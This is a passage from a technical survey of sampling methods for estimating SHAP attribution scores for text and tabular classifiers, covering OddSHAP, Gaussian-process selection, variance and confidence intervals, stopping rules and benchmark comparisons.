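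### Using only the odd part of the value function

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, generalise this argument. They split the value function into an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. The odd part is

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N\setminus S)}{2},$$

and the Shapley values depend on nothing else. In "not very good", raising the output for "not" by 1 exactly cancels the effect of raising the output for "very good" by 1, so if both outputs rise together, no score changes. Paired sampling works well because it allows the regression to fit the odd part separately from the even part.

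Their method, OddSHAP, separates the odd and even parts explicitly by writing the value function in the Fourier basis, as a sum of terms for groups of tokens. Groups with an odd number of tokens contribute only to the odd part and groups with an even number only to the even part, so OddSHAP can ignore pairs, groups of four and so on. A text of 100 tokens still has 161,700 triples, so the method first trains gradient-boosted trees on the sampled outputs and uses them to pick the groups that seem to matter most. It then fits a regression with single tokens and the selected groups.

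OddSHAP works best if a fairly small number of groups accounts for most of the interactions. The trees only choose the groups, and the regression determines the scores, so a missed group makes the estimate less accurate without changing what it converges to. OddSHAP also needs a large enough budget for the trees to find the important groups.

### Letting earlier results choose the next subset

In all the methods so far, the rule for choosing subsets treats every token alike. The SHAP library may prefer small subsets, for instance, but it has no reason to prefer those containing "not". ShaplEIG, which Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, introduced, uses the outputs seen so far to decide which subset to evaluate next. It relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The procedure is:

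1. Evaluate an initial set of subsets and fit the Gaussian process to the outputs.
2. For each candidate subset, calculate how much evaluating it should reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.
3. Evaluate the best candidate, refit the Gaussian process, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
4. Report the Shapley values of the Gaussian process's average prediction.

The Gaussian process assumes that subsets sharing more tokens have more similar outputs. The expected similarity of two subsets falls by some factor for every token that only one of them contains, and the method learns a separate factor for each token. Separate factors matter for text because a single token can change the score a lot. For example, "very good" scores 5 and "not very good" scores −4. The model has to learn that "not" matters far more than "very", and can then choose subsets accordingly.

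Steps 2 and 3 require a lot of computation because refitting time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, and the time for another part of the calculation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. A full run can take hours or days on top of the model evaluations. This is worthwhile when each evaluation means retraining a model, but rarely when it means one pass through a small classifier.

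*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduced this extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634. Its Gaussian process represents only the odd part of the value function and chooses subsets in complementary pairs. The paper proves that, for the same similarity factors, this gives the same estimates and uncertainties from half as many data points. The method also relearns the factors only occasionally and replaces the slowest calculation with a faster one. In tests with a budget of several thousand evaluations, ShapleyOG was on average more accurate than the best non-adaptive methods for the same total time once an evaluation took a tenth of a second. The BERT classifier that Yang and colleagues timed takes about a sixth of that time per evaluation, so adaptive selection is more likely to be worthwhile for larger, slower language models.

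## What theory says about variance and averaging

Averaging more runs, or making one run larger, brings estimates for the same text closer together at a rate that follows from basic statistics. Whether they also get closer to the exact values depends on how the method turns outputs into scores.

### The variance of an average of orderings

Permutation sampling is the simplest case. Let $X$ be the change in output when a given token arrives in a randomly drawn ordering. The average of $X$ over all orderings is the token's Shapley value $\phi$, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how far single orderings typically fall from that average. A run draws $m$ orderings independently and reports the mean of the $m$ changes. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the changes has variance $m\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum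 by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$, which leaves

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between a run's estimate and the exact value. Halving it takes four times as many orderings, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

Across the six orderings of "not very good", adding "good" changes the output by −3, −2, −3, 5, 4 and 4. The average, 0.83, is the SHAP value of "good", and the standard deviation is 3.53. With 25 random orderings, the standard error is 0.71, almost as large as the SHAP value, and the estimate has the wrong sign about one time in eight. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 1,250 orderings. Sampling is unnecessary for three tokens, which have only six orderings, but the same arithmetic applies to texts with too many orderings to enumerate.

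The number of tokens does not appear in the formula, but it determines how many evaluations each ordering takes. Suppose that a word in a 100-token review changes the predicted probability by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 2,000 evaluations, we can sample 20 orderings and get a standard error of 0.011. A standard error of 0.001 takes 2,500 orderings, or about 250,000 evaluations, which is more than an hour at 60 evaluations a second. The number of evaluations grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but each extra decimal place of precision multiplies it by 100.

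### How much reversed orderings save

Following an ordering with its reverse breaks the independence on purpose. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a token's change in an ordering and its change in the reversed one, the average of the two has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}(1+\rho),$$

compared with $\sigma^2/2$ for two independent orderings. For "good", $\rho$ is −0.96. The three possible pairs give 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.47, so about 23 pairs are enough for a standard error of 0.1. That is 46 orderings instead of 1,250.

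Pairing an ordering with its reverse reduces noise more for some tokens than for others. For "very", the average of two independent orderings has a standard deviation of 0.49, and the average of a reversed pair has 0.47. Pairing cancels the noise from two-token interactions, but "very" has only a weak one. Most of its variation comes from the three-token interaction, which pairing does little to reduce.

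Pairing can even waste half the model evaluations. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when at least two of three clue words are present and 0 otherwise. In any ordering, the word added second gets all the credit. Reversing the ordering leaves the same word in second place, so $\rho$ is 1 and the second ordering adds no information. The same happens when KernelSHAP pairs a subset with its complement, because the output for one determines the output for the other.

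Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, in large samples, estimates from $k$ complementary pairs never have a larger variance than estimates from $k$ single subsets, but the pairs use twice as many evaluations. Covert and Lee compare equal budgets and prove that pairing reduces the variance of the unbiased version of KernelSHAP if the value function satisfies a certain condition, though they note that some value functions may not satisfy it. Experiments are therefore needed to measure the gain for text classifiers.

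### Zero variance when at most two tokens interact

Reversed pairs give the exact Shapley value when no more than two tokens ever interact, because $\rho$ is then −1. In the example, raising the output for the full text from −4 to −2 removes the three-token contribution. The changes for "good" become −1, −2, −1, 5, 4 and 4, and each ordering and its reverse now average 1.5, the new Shapley value.

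For paired KernelSHAP, Mayer and Wüthrich's result requires $n-1$ linearly independent subsets and their complements, which is 198 evaluations for 100 tokens. They point out that this also provides a test for interactions, because every such choice of subsets gives the same scores if and only if no group of three or more tokens interacts. Any run-to-run variation in a well-determined paired estimate is therefore evidence that the model has interactions among three or more tokens.

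Fumagalli and colleagues proved that paired KernelSHAP is equivalent to a regression that includes every pair of tokens, provided the sample contains enough different subsets to fit that larger regression. For 100 tokens, the larger regression has 5,050 coefficients, so a run of 2,000 evaluations doesn't meet this condition. Paired KernelSHAP itself can run with about as many subsets as tokens.

### Averaging runs or pooling their subsets

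Someone who has made ten runs can combine them by averaging the ten attribution maps, or by collecting all the sampled subsets and computing the scores once. For permutation sampling, both methods give the same result, because the average of ten averages of 20 orderings is the average of 200 orderings, provided that the runs used different random seeds. If the runs used different numbers of orderings, each map needs a weight proportional to its number.

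The same holds for any method whose scores are a sum with one separate term per sampled subset. Unbiased KernelSHAP is one such method, as the formula in *Adalina* (2026) shows. The subsets from several runs can go into one sum in any order without changing the result.

Ordinary KernelSHAP is different because it solves a regression, and the solution divides by a quantity that also varies from sample to sample. Suppose that this quantity is 0.4 in half of the runs and 0.6 in the other half, with a true value of 0.5. Its reciprocal should be 2, but the average of 1/0.4 and 1/0.6 is 2.08, however many runs contribute. Pooling brings the quantity close to 0.5 before the division. In general, if a run of budget $m$ has bias $B_m$ and variance $V_m$, the average of $R$ runs has an expected squared error of

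$$B_m^2+\frac{V_m}{R}.$$

More runs shrink only the second term. One regression on all $Rm$ subsets reduces both.

The bias is largest when a run has too few subsets to determine the scores, so that the software has to choose among many solutions. Musco and Witter choose the one closest to an equal split of the total. Suppose that each run on "not very good" evaluates just one complementary pair, besides the empty and full inputs. The pair determines one token's score, and the other two tokens share the remainder equally:

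| Pair evaluated | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "very good" | −5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "very" and "not good" | −1.75 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| "good" and "not very" | −2.25 | −2.25 | 0.5 |
| Average of many runs | −3 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Exact value | −4.67 | −0.17 | 0.83 |

Averaging thousands of these runs gives a very stable attribution map in which "good" has a negative attribution. If three runs draw the three different pairs, a single regression on their pooled subsets gives the exact SHAP values.

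Pooling also helps when the runs have no bias. Suppose one run evaluates the pairs for "not" and "good", and another evaluates the pairs for "very" and "good". The scores for "not", "very" and "good" are −5, 0.5 and 0.5 in the first run and −4, −0.5 and 0.5 in the second, so their averages are −4.5, 0 and 0.5. The pooled regression gives −4.6, −0.1 and 0.7, with errors two-fifths as large as those of the averages. If the regression counts the repeated pair for "good" only once, it gives the exact values.

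Pooling can also avoid repeated evaluations in the SHAP library. Its KernelSHAP always includes the same 200 subsets for a 100-token text, so in ten runs of 2,000 evaluations each, 1,800 of the 20,000 evaluations repeat earlier ones. Storing the outputs or making one larger run avoids this.

### When subsets barely outnumber tokens

A regression with almost as many unknowns as data points fits the data closely and is unreliable. KernelSHAP on 100 tokens has 99 unknowns, because the scores must add up to a fixed total. For a regression with $p$ unknowns and $m$ normally distributed data points, the textbook result is that the variance of each coefficient is proportional to $1/(m-p-1)$ instead of $1/m$. Masked texts do not follow a normal distribution, so the formula is only a rough guide here. For a total budget of 2,000 evaluations it gives the following:

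| Runs averaged | Subsets per run | Variance relative to the $1/m$ law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 500 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 200 | 2 |
| 16 | 125 | 5 |

Splitting a budget into ten runs of 200 subsets about doubles the variance, while splitting it into four runs of 500 increases it only slightly. The formula no longer applies at 100 subsets or fewer, and below 99 the regression has no unique solution. Permutation sampling has no such threshold, because even one ordering gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of every score.

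Averaging KernelSHAP runs is harmless when each run uses many times more subsets than there are tokens. Covert and Lee's experiment supports this. They estimated the SHAP values of one census prediction 250 times, and nearly all of the error was variance rather than bias. But census records have only about a dozen features, so a few hundred subsets was already many times the number of features.

### Asymptotic normality and confidence intervals

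A standard error becomes more useful when one also knows the shape of the error distribution. For permutation sampling the central limit theorem settles this. The average of many independent orderings has an approximately normal distribution around the exact value, so the interval

$$\hat\phi \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

contains the exact value in about 95% of runs. Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the changes the run observed. Such a confidence interval needs no extra model evaluations.

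KernelSHAP took longer to analyse. Covert and Lee proved that the variance of their unbiased version falls as $1/m$. For the original they could only multiply the variance by the number of samples, plot the product, and find that it stayed constant. Mayer and Wüthrich supplied the proof in 2025. As $m$ grows, the error of KernelSHAP, multiplied by $\sqrt m$, approaches a normal distribution with covariance matrix

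$$\mathcal T=\mathcal J^{-1}\,\mathcal I\,\mathcal J^{-1}.$$

The matrix $\mathcal J$ depends only on how KernelSHAP samples subsets. The matrix $\mathcal I$ contains the squares of the residuals, which are the differences between the model's outputs and the sums of the tokens' scores. KernelSHAP's estimates are therefore noisier when these sums fit the model's outputs less well. If the model has no interactions between tokens, the estimates are exact once the sampled subsets determine the scores uniquely.

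Mayer and Wüthrich tested the formula on a made-up value function with four players, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes. The predicted and observed standard deviations agreed well even at the smallest size, 256 subsets. But that size gives 64 draws per player from only 14 different subsets, and the study kept only samples that determined the scores. Sampling 2,000 subsets of a 100-token text gives 20 draws per token, and nearly all the subsets are different, so the test gives little evidence of how many subsets the formula needs to be accurate there.

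They also used the covariance matrices to compare paired KernelSHAP with paired permutation sampling for ten players. One pair of orderings was more informative than one pair of subsets but required ten times as many evaluations. After adjusting for that, KernelSHAP performed better. In the "not very good" example, both methods have a standard deviation of 0.47 per pair, but a pair of subsets takes two evaluations, compared with four for a pair of orderings.

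The normal approximation is poor when a token's effect is large but rare. For example, a review might contain 20 words of praise, any one of which is enough for the classifier to output 1 instead of 0. In every ordering, the first of these words added gets a credit of 1 and the other 19 get 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.05. In a run of 20 orderings, any given word has a 36% chance of never being first. About seven of the 20 words therefore get a score of 0, and their estimated standard error is also 0 because every observed change was 0. Their confidence intervals have no width and miss the exact value. The true standard error is 0.049, about as large as the Shapley value.

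A 95% interval applies to only one token at a time, so in a map of 100 tokens, about five intervals will miss the true value. For all 100 intervals to contain their true values with 95% probability, the simplest correction replaces 1.96 with 3.48. Keeping the intervals the same width then takes about three times as many samples.

### Stopping rules and forecasts

The regression does not produce a separate estimate for each subset, so KernelSHAP has no list of changes whose spread one could measure. Covert and Lee's solution combines small runs with pooling:

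1. While sampling, fit a separate regression to each small batch of $b$ subsets.
2. Measure the covariance of the batch estimates.
3. Multiply it by $b/m$ to approximate the covariance of an estimate from all $m$ subsets.
4. Take the scores themselves from one regression on all the subsets.

The SHAP values come from the pooled fit, and the batches are used only to estimate their uncertainty, so the bias of small runs does not affect the scores. Batches with barely more subsets than the text has tokens would exaggerate the variance. By the rough formula above, batches of 200 subsets for a 100-token text would overstate the variance of a 2,000-subset fit by a factor of about 1.9, making the intervals about 40% too wide.

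Dividing the standard deviation across $R$ runs by $\sqrt R$ estimates the standard error of their average. This estimate is imprecise when there are few runs. With five runs, the standard deviation is typically off by about a third, and a 95% interval should use a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96.

Covert and Lee stop sampling when the largest standard error of any token falls below a fraction $t$ of the distance between the highest and lowest scores. They suggest $t=0.01$. Because the variance falls as $1/m$, the same quantities also predict the required number of samples in advance:

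$$\hat N=\frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i \hat\sigma_i}{\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i}\right)^2.$$

For permutation sampling on "not very good", the largest standard deviation is 3.73, for "not", and the scores span 5.5. The rule then gives about 4,600 orderings, or 74 pairs if each ordering is paired with its reverse. Covert and Lee compared such forecasts with the number of samples actually needed. Early forecasts were somewhat too high, and later ones were more accurate.

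The rule measures error against the whole range of scores, so it doesn't guarantee that small scores are precise. If the scores in a long review range from −0.1 to 0.1, sampling stops once every standard error is below 0.002. Many words may have scores of around 0.001, and their signs are still uncertain when sampling stops.

### Guarantees for a finite budget

Normality is a statement about large samples. Finite-sample guarantees instead give a budget at which the error is small with a chosen probability. The theorem for Leverage SHAP concerns the regression's misfit, the weighted sum of squared residuals over all subsets, which is smallest at the exact Shapley values. Musco and Witter prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the estimated scores have a misfit at most $1+\epsilon$ times that minimum if the expected number of evaluations is of the order

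$$n\log\frac n\delta+\frac{n}{\epsilon\delta}.$$

A misfit is hard to interpret, so they convert the result into a bound on the scores themselves:

$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

The left side is the total squared error over all tokens, and $\|\phi\|^2$ is the sum of the squared Shapley values. The factor $\gamma$ measures how much the additive scores leave unexplained relative to how much they explain. It is 0 for a model without interactions and 1.68 for the phrase "not very good". For fixed $\gamma$ and relative error, the budget grows only slightly faster than the number of tokens.

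The bound requires that the Shapley values are not all equal, since otherwise the denominator of $\gamma$ would be zero. Computing $\gamma$ takes the outputs for all $2^n$ subsets. A factor like $\gamma$ is hard to avoid because, as Musco and Witter explain, guaranteeing each estimate to within a given percentage of its exact value is NP-hard.

The theorem also covers paired sampling, but its bound can be far too pessimistic there. In "not very good", about 99% of the squared residual is the part that a subset shares with its complement, and pairing cancels that part. The proof assumes the method includes each pair independently, which the released code does not do. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds, but they have not proved it.

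Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for KernelSHAP itself. To keep the distance between the estimated and exact maps below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the number of sampled subsets has to be of the order

$$\frac{G}{\delta\varepsilon^2}+\eta\log\frac n\delta.$$

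The first term follows the familiar rule that halving the error takes four times as many subsets. $G$ depends on the residuals, weighted by how rarely the method samples each subset. The second term reflects how many subsets the regression needs to be stable, whatever the target accuracy. Its factor $\eta$ is about $n$ for Leverage SHAP and $n\log n$ for KernelSHAP. With 100 tokens and a 10% chance of failure, the second term is roughly 700 subsets for Leverage SHAP and 3,200 for KernelSHAP, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

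For unbiased KernelSHAP the second term disappears because there is no regression to stabilise, but $G$ depends on the outputs themselves instead of the residuals. In a long text the outputs are usually much larger than the residuals, which is why the unbiased version is noisier.

The theorem covers subsets sampled independently, with or without repetition. It does not cover paired sampling, which Chen and colleagues study only in experiments, or the other refinements in the SHAP library. The guarantee therefore applies to a simpler algorithm than the one most people run. It also depends strongly on $\delta$. Reducing the chance of failure from 10% to 1% multiplies the first term by ten, whereas under the normal approximation a factor of about 2.5 would be enough.

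Chen and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot compute the quantities in their bound, and suggest a practical check. The user treats the scores from one large run as exact and measures the error of a much smaller run against them. If the large run has 100 times the budget, its own error is about a tenth of the smaller run's. The user can then estimate the error at other budgets from the $1/\sqrt m$ rate. Chen and colleagues call the method heuristic and found that it worked well.

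### Separating two tokens in a ranking

People often read an attribution map as a ranking, and want to know whether one word matters more than another. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between two tokens' Shapley values and $\sigma_D$ the standard deviation, over orderings, of the difference between their changes. The estimated gap has a standard error of $\sigma_D/\sqrt m$, so ranking the two correctly with 95% probability takes about

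$$m=\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_D}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

orderings. For "good" and "very", $\Delta$ is 1 and $\sigma_D$ is 3.46, which gives 33 orderings. With half the gap it would take four times as many. The same law applies to whole runs, so the number of runs needed to separate two tokens grows with the inverse square of the gap between them.

Long texts have small gaps between tokens because more tokens share the same range of scores. If 100 tokens are spread evenly over a range of 0.1 and $\sigma_D$ is 0.05, neighbours in the ranking are about 0.001 apart, and separating two of them takes about 6,800 orderings, or three hours at 60 evaluations a second. If a text twice as long has the same range and noise, its gaps are half as large and each ordering takes twice as many evaluations, so separating neighbours takes eight times as many evaluations. Sampling never settles the order of two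 tokens with equal Shapley values, such as any two of the 20 words of praise.

A token far from the others needs much less sampling, so finding the few most important tokens is an easier problem than ranking all of them. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP@k*, designed a stopping rule for it, motivated by lenders who must give rejected applicants the main reasons. The rule uses a confidence interval for each feature:

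1. Put the $k$ features with the highest estimates in one group and the rest in another.
2. Find the lowest lower end of any interval in the top group, and the highest upper end of any interval in the other.
3. Stop when the second number exceeds the first by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$.

The result may include a feature whose SHAP value is up to $\epsilon$ below that of the true $k$-th feature. The usual alternative is to keep sampling until every interval is narrower than $\epsilon$, which uses most of the samples on features that are already clearly in or out of the top $k$. For methods that can sample one feature at a time, Kariyappa and colleagues also direct new samples to the two features that still prevent a decision. KernelSHAP cannot do this because it estimates all the scores together.

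They tested both ideas on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, looking for the top four features with a tolerance of 0.005 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure. For the dataset with 61 features, the new stopping rule reduced the number of evaluations KernelSHAP needed from 221,114 to 27,632. When each feature was sampled separately, the two ideas together reduced the number from 397,607 to 27,982. These are still large numbers of evaluations for a language model. For the dataset with 11 features, the best method used 3,184 evaluations, more than the 2,048 that exact computation would take. A one-in-a-million failure rate also relies on the extreme tail of the normal approximation, where it is least reliable.

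SHAP@k does not rank the top features. To rank them, Kariyappa and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure for the top one, the top two and so on. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) presents two methods that verify the top $K$ ranks at a chosen error rate. StableSHAP gives extra samples to features that rank high and are hard to tell apart. In one example, the leading feature needed only its initial 100 samples because it was far ahead of the next. SPRT-SHAP, which uses KernelSHAP, gave more stable rankings but sometimes did not finish.

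### Predicting agreement between averages

Researchers often report how well two runs agree, as a correlation between their attribution maps. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, for the reliability of psychological tests, predicts how that correlation rises with averaging. Treat each score in a run as the token's exact value plus a random error. Let $V_T$ be the variance of the exact values across the tokens of the text and $V_E$ the variance of the errors. Two runs share the exact values but not the errors, so the correlation between them is

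$$r=\frac{V_T}{V_T+V_E}.$$

Averaging $R$ runs divides $V_E$ by $R$. Substituting this and rearranging gives the correlation to expect between two averages of $R$ runs each:

$$r_R=\frac{Rr}{1+(R-1)r}.$$

| Correlation between single runs | Between averages of 5 | Between averages of 10 | Runs per average for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 5 |

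For "not very good", $r$ is 0.39 when a run is one ordering and 0.96 when it is a reversed pair. Averaging 25 single orderings raises $r$ to 0.94, slightly below the value for one reversed pair.

Under the same assumptions, if two runs correlate at $r$ with each other, each correlates at $\sqrt r$ with the exact values. Two runs that correlate at 0.5 therefore each correlate at about 0.71 with the exact values, so disagreement between runs overstates how far each is from those values.

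The formula assumes that the runs are independent, have the same budget, and have errors that average to zero and are unrelated to the exact values. Small KernelSHAP runs violate the condition on the errors. Any bias the runs share counts as part of $V_T$, so the predicted agreement approaches 1 even when the averages converge to the wrong map, as they did for the runs with a single complementary pair. The formula describes averaged maps, but one regression on the pooled subsets can do better than it predicts.

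Estimating $r$ from two runs on one short text is unreliable, because a correlation over 15 tokens varies a lot by chance. The formula also applies to the Pearson correlation of scores, which a few large values can dominate. In a 100-word review where three words carry most of the sentiment, two runs may correlate at 0.95 while ranking the other 97 words almost at random. Rank correlation and the overlap of the top tokens have no equally simple formula, because they depend on the score gaps between tokens of adjacent rank.

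## Experiments in which the exact values are known

Formulas for sampling error contain constants that depend on how a text's tokens interact, and nobody can compute those constants in advance for a long text. Researchers therefore test estimators on cases where they can also compute the exact SHAP values. They run an estimator many times at each of several budgets and measure how far each attribution map is from the exact one.

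### Where the exact values come from

With up to about 16 tokens, researchers can compute exact SHAP values by evaluating every subset. They often store the outputs so that later experiments can reuse them without rerunning the model. Decision trees allow much larger inputs, because TreeSHAP quickly computes exact values for a hundred features. Researchers can also write the value function as a formula with a handful of inputs, which requires no trained model. Benchmark papers use the game-theory term "player" for a token, an image patch or a table column.

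Most of these experiments report the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the estimated and exact value, averaged over the players. Some divide the total squared error by the sum of the squared exact values, so that errors can be compared across models with different output scales. A normalised error of 0.01 means that the distance between the vectors of estimated and exact values is a tenth of the exact vector's length.

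Averaging repeated runs of an unbiased method reduces its squared error in proportion to the number of runs. If such a method has eight times the squared error of another at the same budget, the average of eight of its runs is about as accurate as a single run of the better method.

### Bias and variance over hundreds of runs

Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one census prediction and found that nearly all of its error was variance. To check that this prediction was not unusual, they made 100 runs of 256 samples for each of 100 predictions from three tabular datasets. On the census data, KernelSHAP had an average variance of 0.0007 and a squared bias that rounded to 0.0000. Pairing each subset with its complement lowered the variance to 0.0001.

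The unbiased version of KernelSHAP had a variance of 0.0208 and an apparent squared bias of 0.0002. Its true bias is provably zero, but the average of 100 runs still has a hundredth of the variance of one run, which is 0.0002. On the German credit dataset, the variance was 0.2561 and the apparent squared bias was 0.0026, again a hundredth. Averaging 100 runs therefore reduced the squared error about a hundredfold, as the theory predicts. For the same reason, an experiment with 100 runs cannot detect a squared bias much smaller than a hundredth of the variance.

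Covert and Lee also compared how many samples each estimator needs for the same accuracy. They explained 100 predictions per dataset, with 100 runs of 2,048 samples for each, and expressed the results relative to paired KernelSHAP:

| Dataset | Unbiased | Unbiased, paired | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 381 | 129 | 12.7 | 1 |
| Bank marketing | 176 | 91 | 7.4 | 1 |
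| German credit | 17,437 | 422 | 13.7 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 90 | 40 | 2.5 | 1 |

Pairing made KernelSHAP about nine times as fast on average. It helped least on the breast cancer data, where the model is a logistic regression on 100 gene measurements, and this is the only one of the four datasets with about as many players as a paragraph has tokens. The figures may also overstate the reduction in model evaluations. Covert and Lee's pseudocode counts a subset and its complement as one sample, and if the table counts the same way, the average gain per evaluation is about 4.5 times.

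Mayer and Wüthrich tested their normal approximation on a four-player formula in which each subset's output is $e^{s}-1$, where $s$ is the sum of fixed weights (−0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and −0.2) for the players present. Across 1,000 runs at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536, the standard deviation between runs fell in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size, and pairing clearly reduced it at every size.

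They then compared paired KernelSHAP with paired permutation sampling on the same formula. The total variance per pair was almost the same, 0.00151 for KernelSHAP and 0.00165 for permutation sampling. But by their count, a pair of subsets in KernelSHAP takes two evaluations and a pair of orderings in permutation sampling takes eight, so KernelSHAP was about four times as efficient.

Permutation sampling did better in a five-player example where players 1 and 2 interact only with each other, and players 3, 4 and 5 interact among themselves in a more complicated way. One ordering and its reverse gave the exact values for players 1 and 2, while KernelSHAP still gave player 1 a value of −0.859 instead of −0.815 after 100 random pairs of subsets. One pair of orderings was far too few for players 3, 4 and 5, and gave player 4 a value of 1.48 instead of 0.60.

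With five players there are only 15 complementary pairs of subsets, so 100 draws cover nearly all of them. KernelSHAP's remaining error therefore comes mostly from drawing some pairs more often than their probabilities predict. Olsen and Jullum's corrected weights reduce this noise, and in their experiments they reached the same accuracy with 5% to 50% fewer subsets.

### Leverage SHAP against the SHAP library

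Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP, which draws every subset size equally often, on eight tabular datasets. They used tree models, computed the exact values with TreeSHAP, and ran the method 100 times at each budget from 5 to 160 evaluations per feature. The table gives the mean normalised error at 10 evaluations per feature for every dataset except iris, which has so few features that this budget is enough to evaluate every subset.

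| Dataset | Features | Plain KernelSHAP | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP | Leverage SHAP as share of library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.0266 | 0.0034 | 0.0003 | 9% |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.0553 | 0.0093 | 0.0023 | 25% |
| Adult | 12 | 0.0673 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 | 48% |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.0465 | 0.0117 | 0.0072 | 61% |
| Independent | 60 | 0.0264 | 0.0047 | 0.0029 | 61% |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0604 | 0.0076 | 0.0053 | 70% |
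| Communities | 101 | 0.1200 | 0.0233 | 0.0156 | 67% |

Leverage SHAP's error is on average about half that of the library's KernelSHAP, but the advantage shrinks as the number of features grows. With 8 features, the library's error is eleven times as large. With 101 features, the library needs about 1.5 times the budget to match Leverage SHAP's error.

The improvement from plain KernelSHAP to the library's version, which adds the complement of each sampled subset and avoids repeats, is larger. On the Communities dataset of crime rates, the library's version reduced the error by a factor of five. It would take the average of about eight plain KernelSHAP runs to match one Leverage SHAP run, with 1,010 evaluations in each run.

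For the Communities data, a normalised error of 0.0156 means that the estimated map differs from the exact one by an eighth of the exact map's length. If the positive and negative scores roughly balance, two such runs correlate at about 0.98, compared with 0.89 for two runs of plain KernelSHAP. In both cases, features with scores well below the average size can still have the wrong sign.

Musco and Witter also varied $\gamma$, which measures how much of the output the additive scores leave unexplained. The error of every regression method grew with $\gamma$. Models whose inputs interact more strongly than the tree models' inputs would therefore have larger errors at the same budget.

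### Text and image models

Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP, which fits only the odd part of the value function, on eight tasks, explaining 30 predictions in each. Two of the tasks use neural networks. DistilBERT, a compact language model, rates the sentiment of 14-token excerpts from film reviews, and a vision transformer classifies photographs divided into 16 patches. For both, they computed exact values by evaluating every subset of tokens or patches. The other six tasks use tree models on 15 to 101 features.

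With roughly 100 evaluations per player, the estimators' mean squared errors differ widely. The table gives each error as a multiple of Leverage SHAP's error on the same task.

| Estimator | Reviews, 14 tokens | Photos, 16 patches | Estate, 15 features | Cancer, 30 features | Crime, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1,440 | 1,705 | 1,722 | 2,281 | 11,126 |
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 16 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
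| SVARM | 4.8 | 1.6 | 97 | 109 | 20 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.001 | 1.3 | not run |
| Regression MSR | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 9.4 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Fixed design | 21 | 15 | 0.005 | 0.02 | not run |

On the film reviews, Regression MSR, which fits decision trees and corrects their errors, was the most accurate, with OddSHAP close behind. Permutation sampling had 20 times the squared error of Regression MSR, so matching one Regression MSR run would require averaging about 20 permutation sampling runs, or nearly 29,000 evaluations. Exact computation would take fewer, because a 14-token text has only 16,384 subsets. SVARM, which averages whole outputs instead of changes in output, was more accurate than permutation sampling on the reviews and photographs but had more than five times the error of permutation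 sampling on the crime data. This fits the expectation that whole outputs become too noisy when there are many players.

PolySHAP with all pairs and triples has 469 coefficients for the 14-token reviews, with about three evaluations for each. The ratio is the same for Estate, a house-price task. PolySHAP lowered the error of Leverage SHAP about a thousandfold on Estate but did not improve on Leverage SHAP on the reviews. The difference must come from the models being explained, because the trees for Estate apparently have few interactions among more than three features, while DistilBERT has many.

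The last row of the table supports this explanation. The fixed design evaluates a predetermined set of subsets and assumes that groups of five or more players never interact. It was the most accurate method on the cancer data and among the least accurate on both neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated how much of the output came from interactions of each size, and found that interactions among five or more players were negligible in the tree models but not in the neural networks.

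They also tested how many interaction terms OddSHAP should include. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 regression terms, its error was at least six times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on every task they plotted, and 62 times smaller on the cancer data. Adding many more terms led to overfitting and reversed the gains. For the film reviews, 10,000 evaluations are 61% of all subsets, so nobody would use that budget in practice.

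In a separate comparison at the same budget, pairing helped on every task. None of these models came close to the three-clue-word case, where complements add no information.

### Choosing subsets adaptively

Two methods use a Gaussian process to choose which subset to evaluate next, and they were tested at different budgets. Rundel and colleagues gave one of them, ShaplEIG, at most 512 evaluations on 15 tasks with 8 to 101 players. Three tasks were image classifiers with 9, 14 and 16 patches, and none involved text. ShaplEIG was the most accurate method overall. Regression MSR sometimes matched it, and other methods were more accurate only over short ranges of the budget and by small margins.

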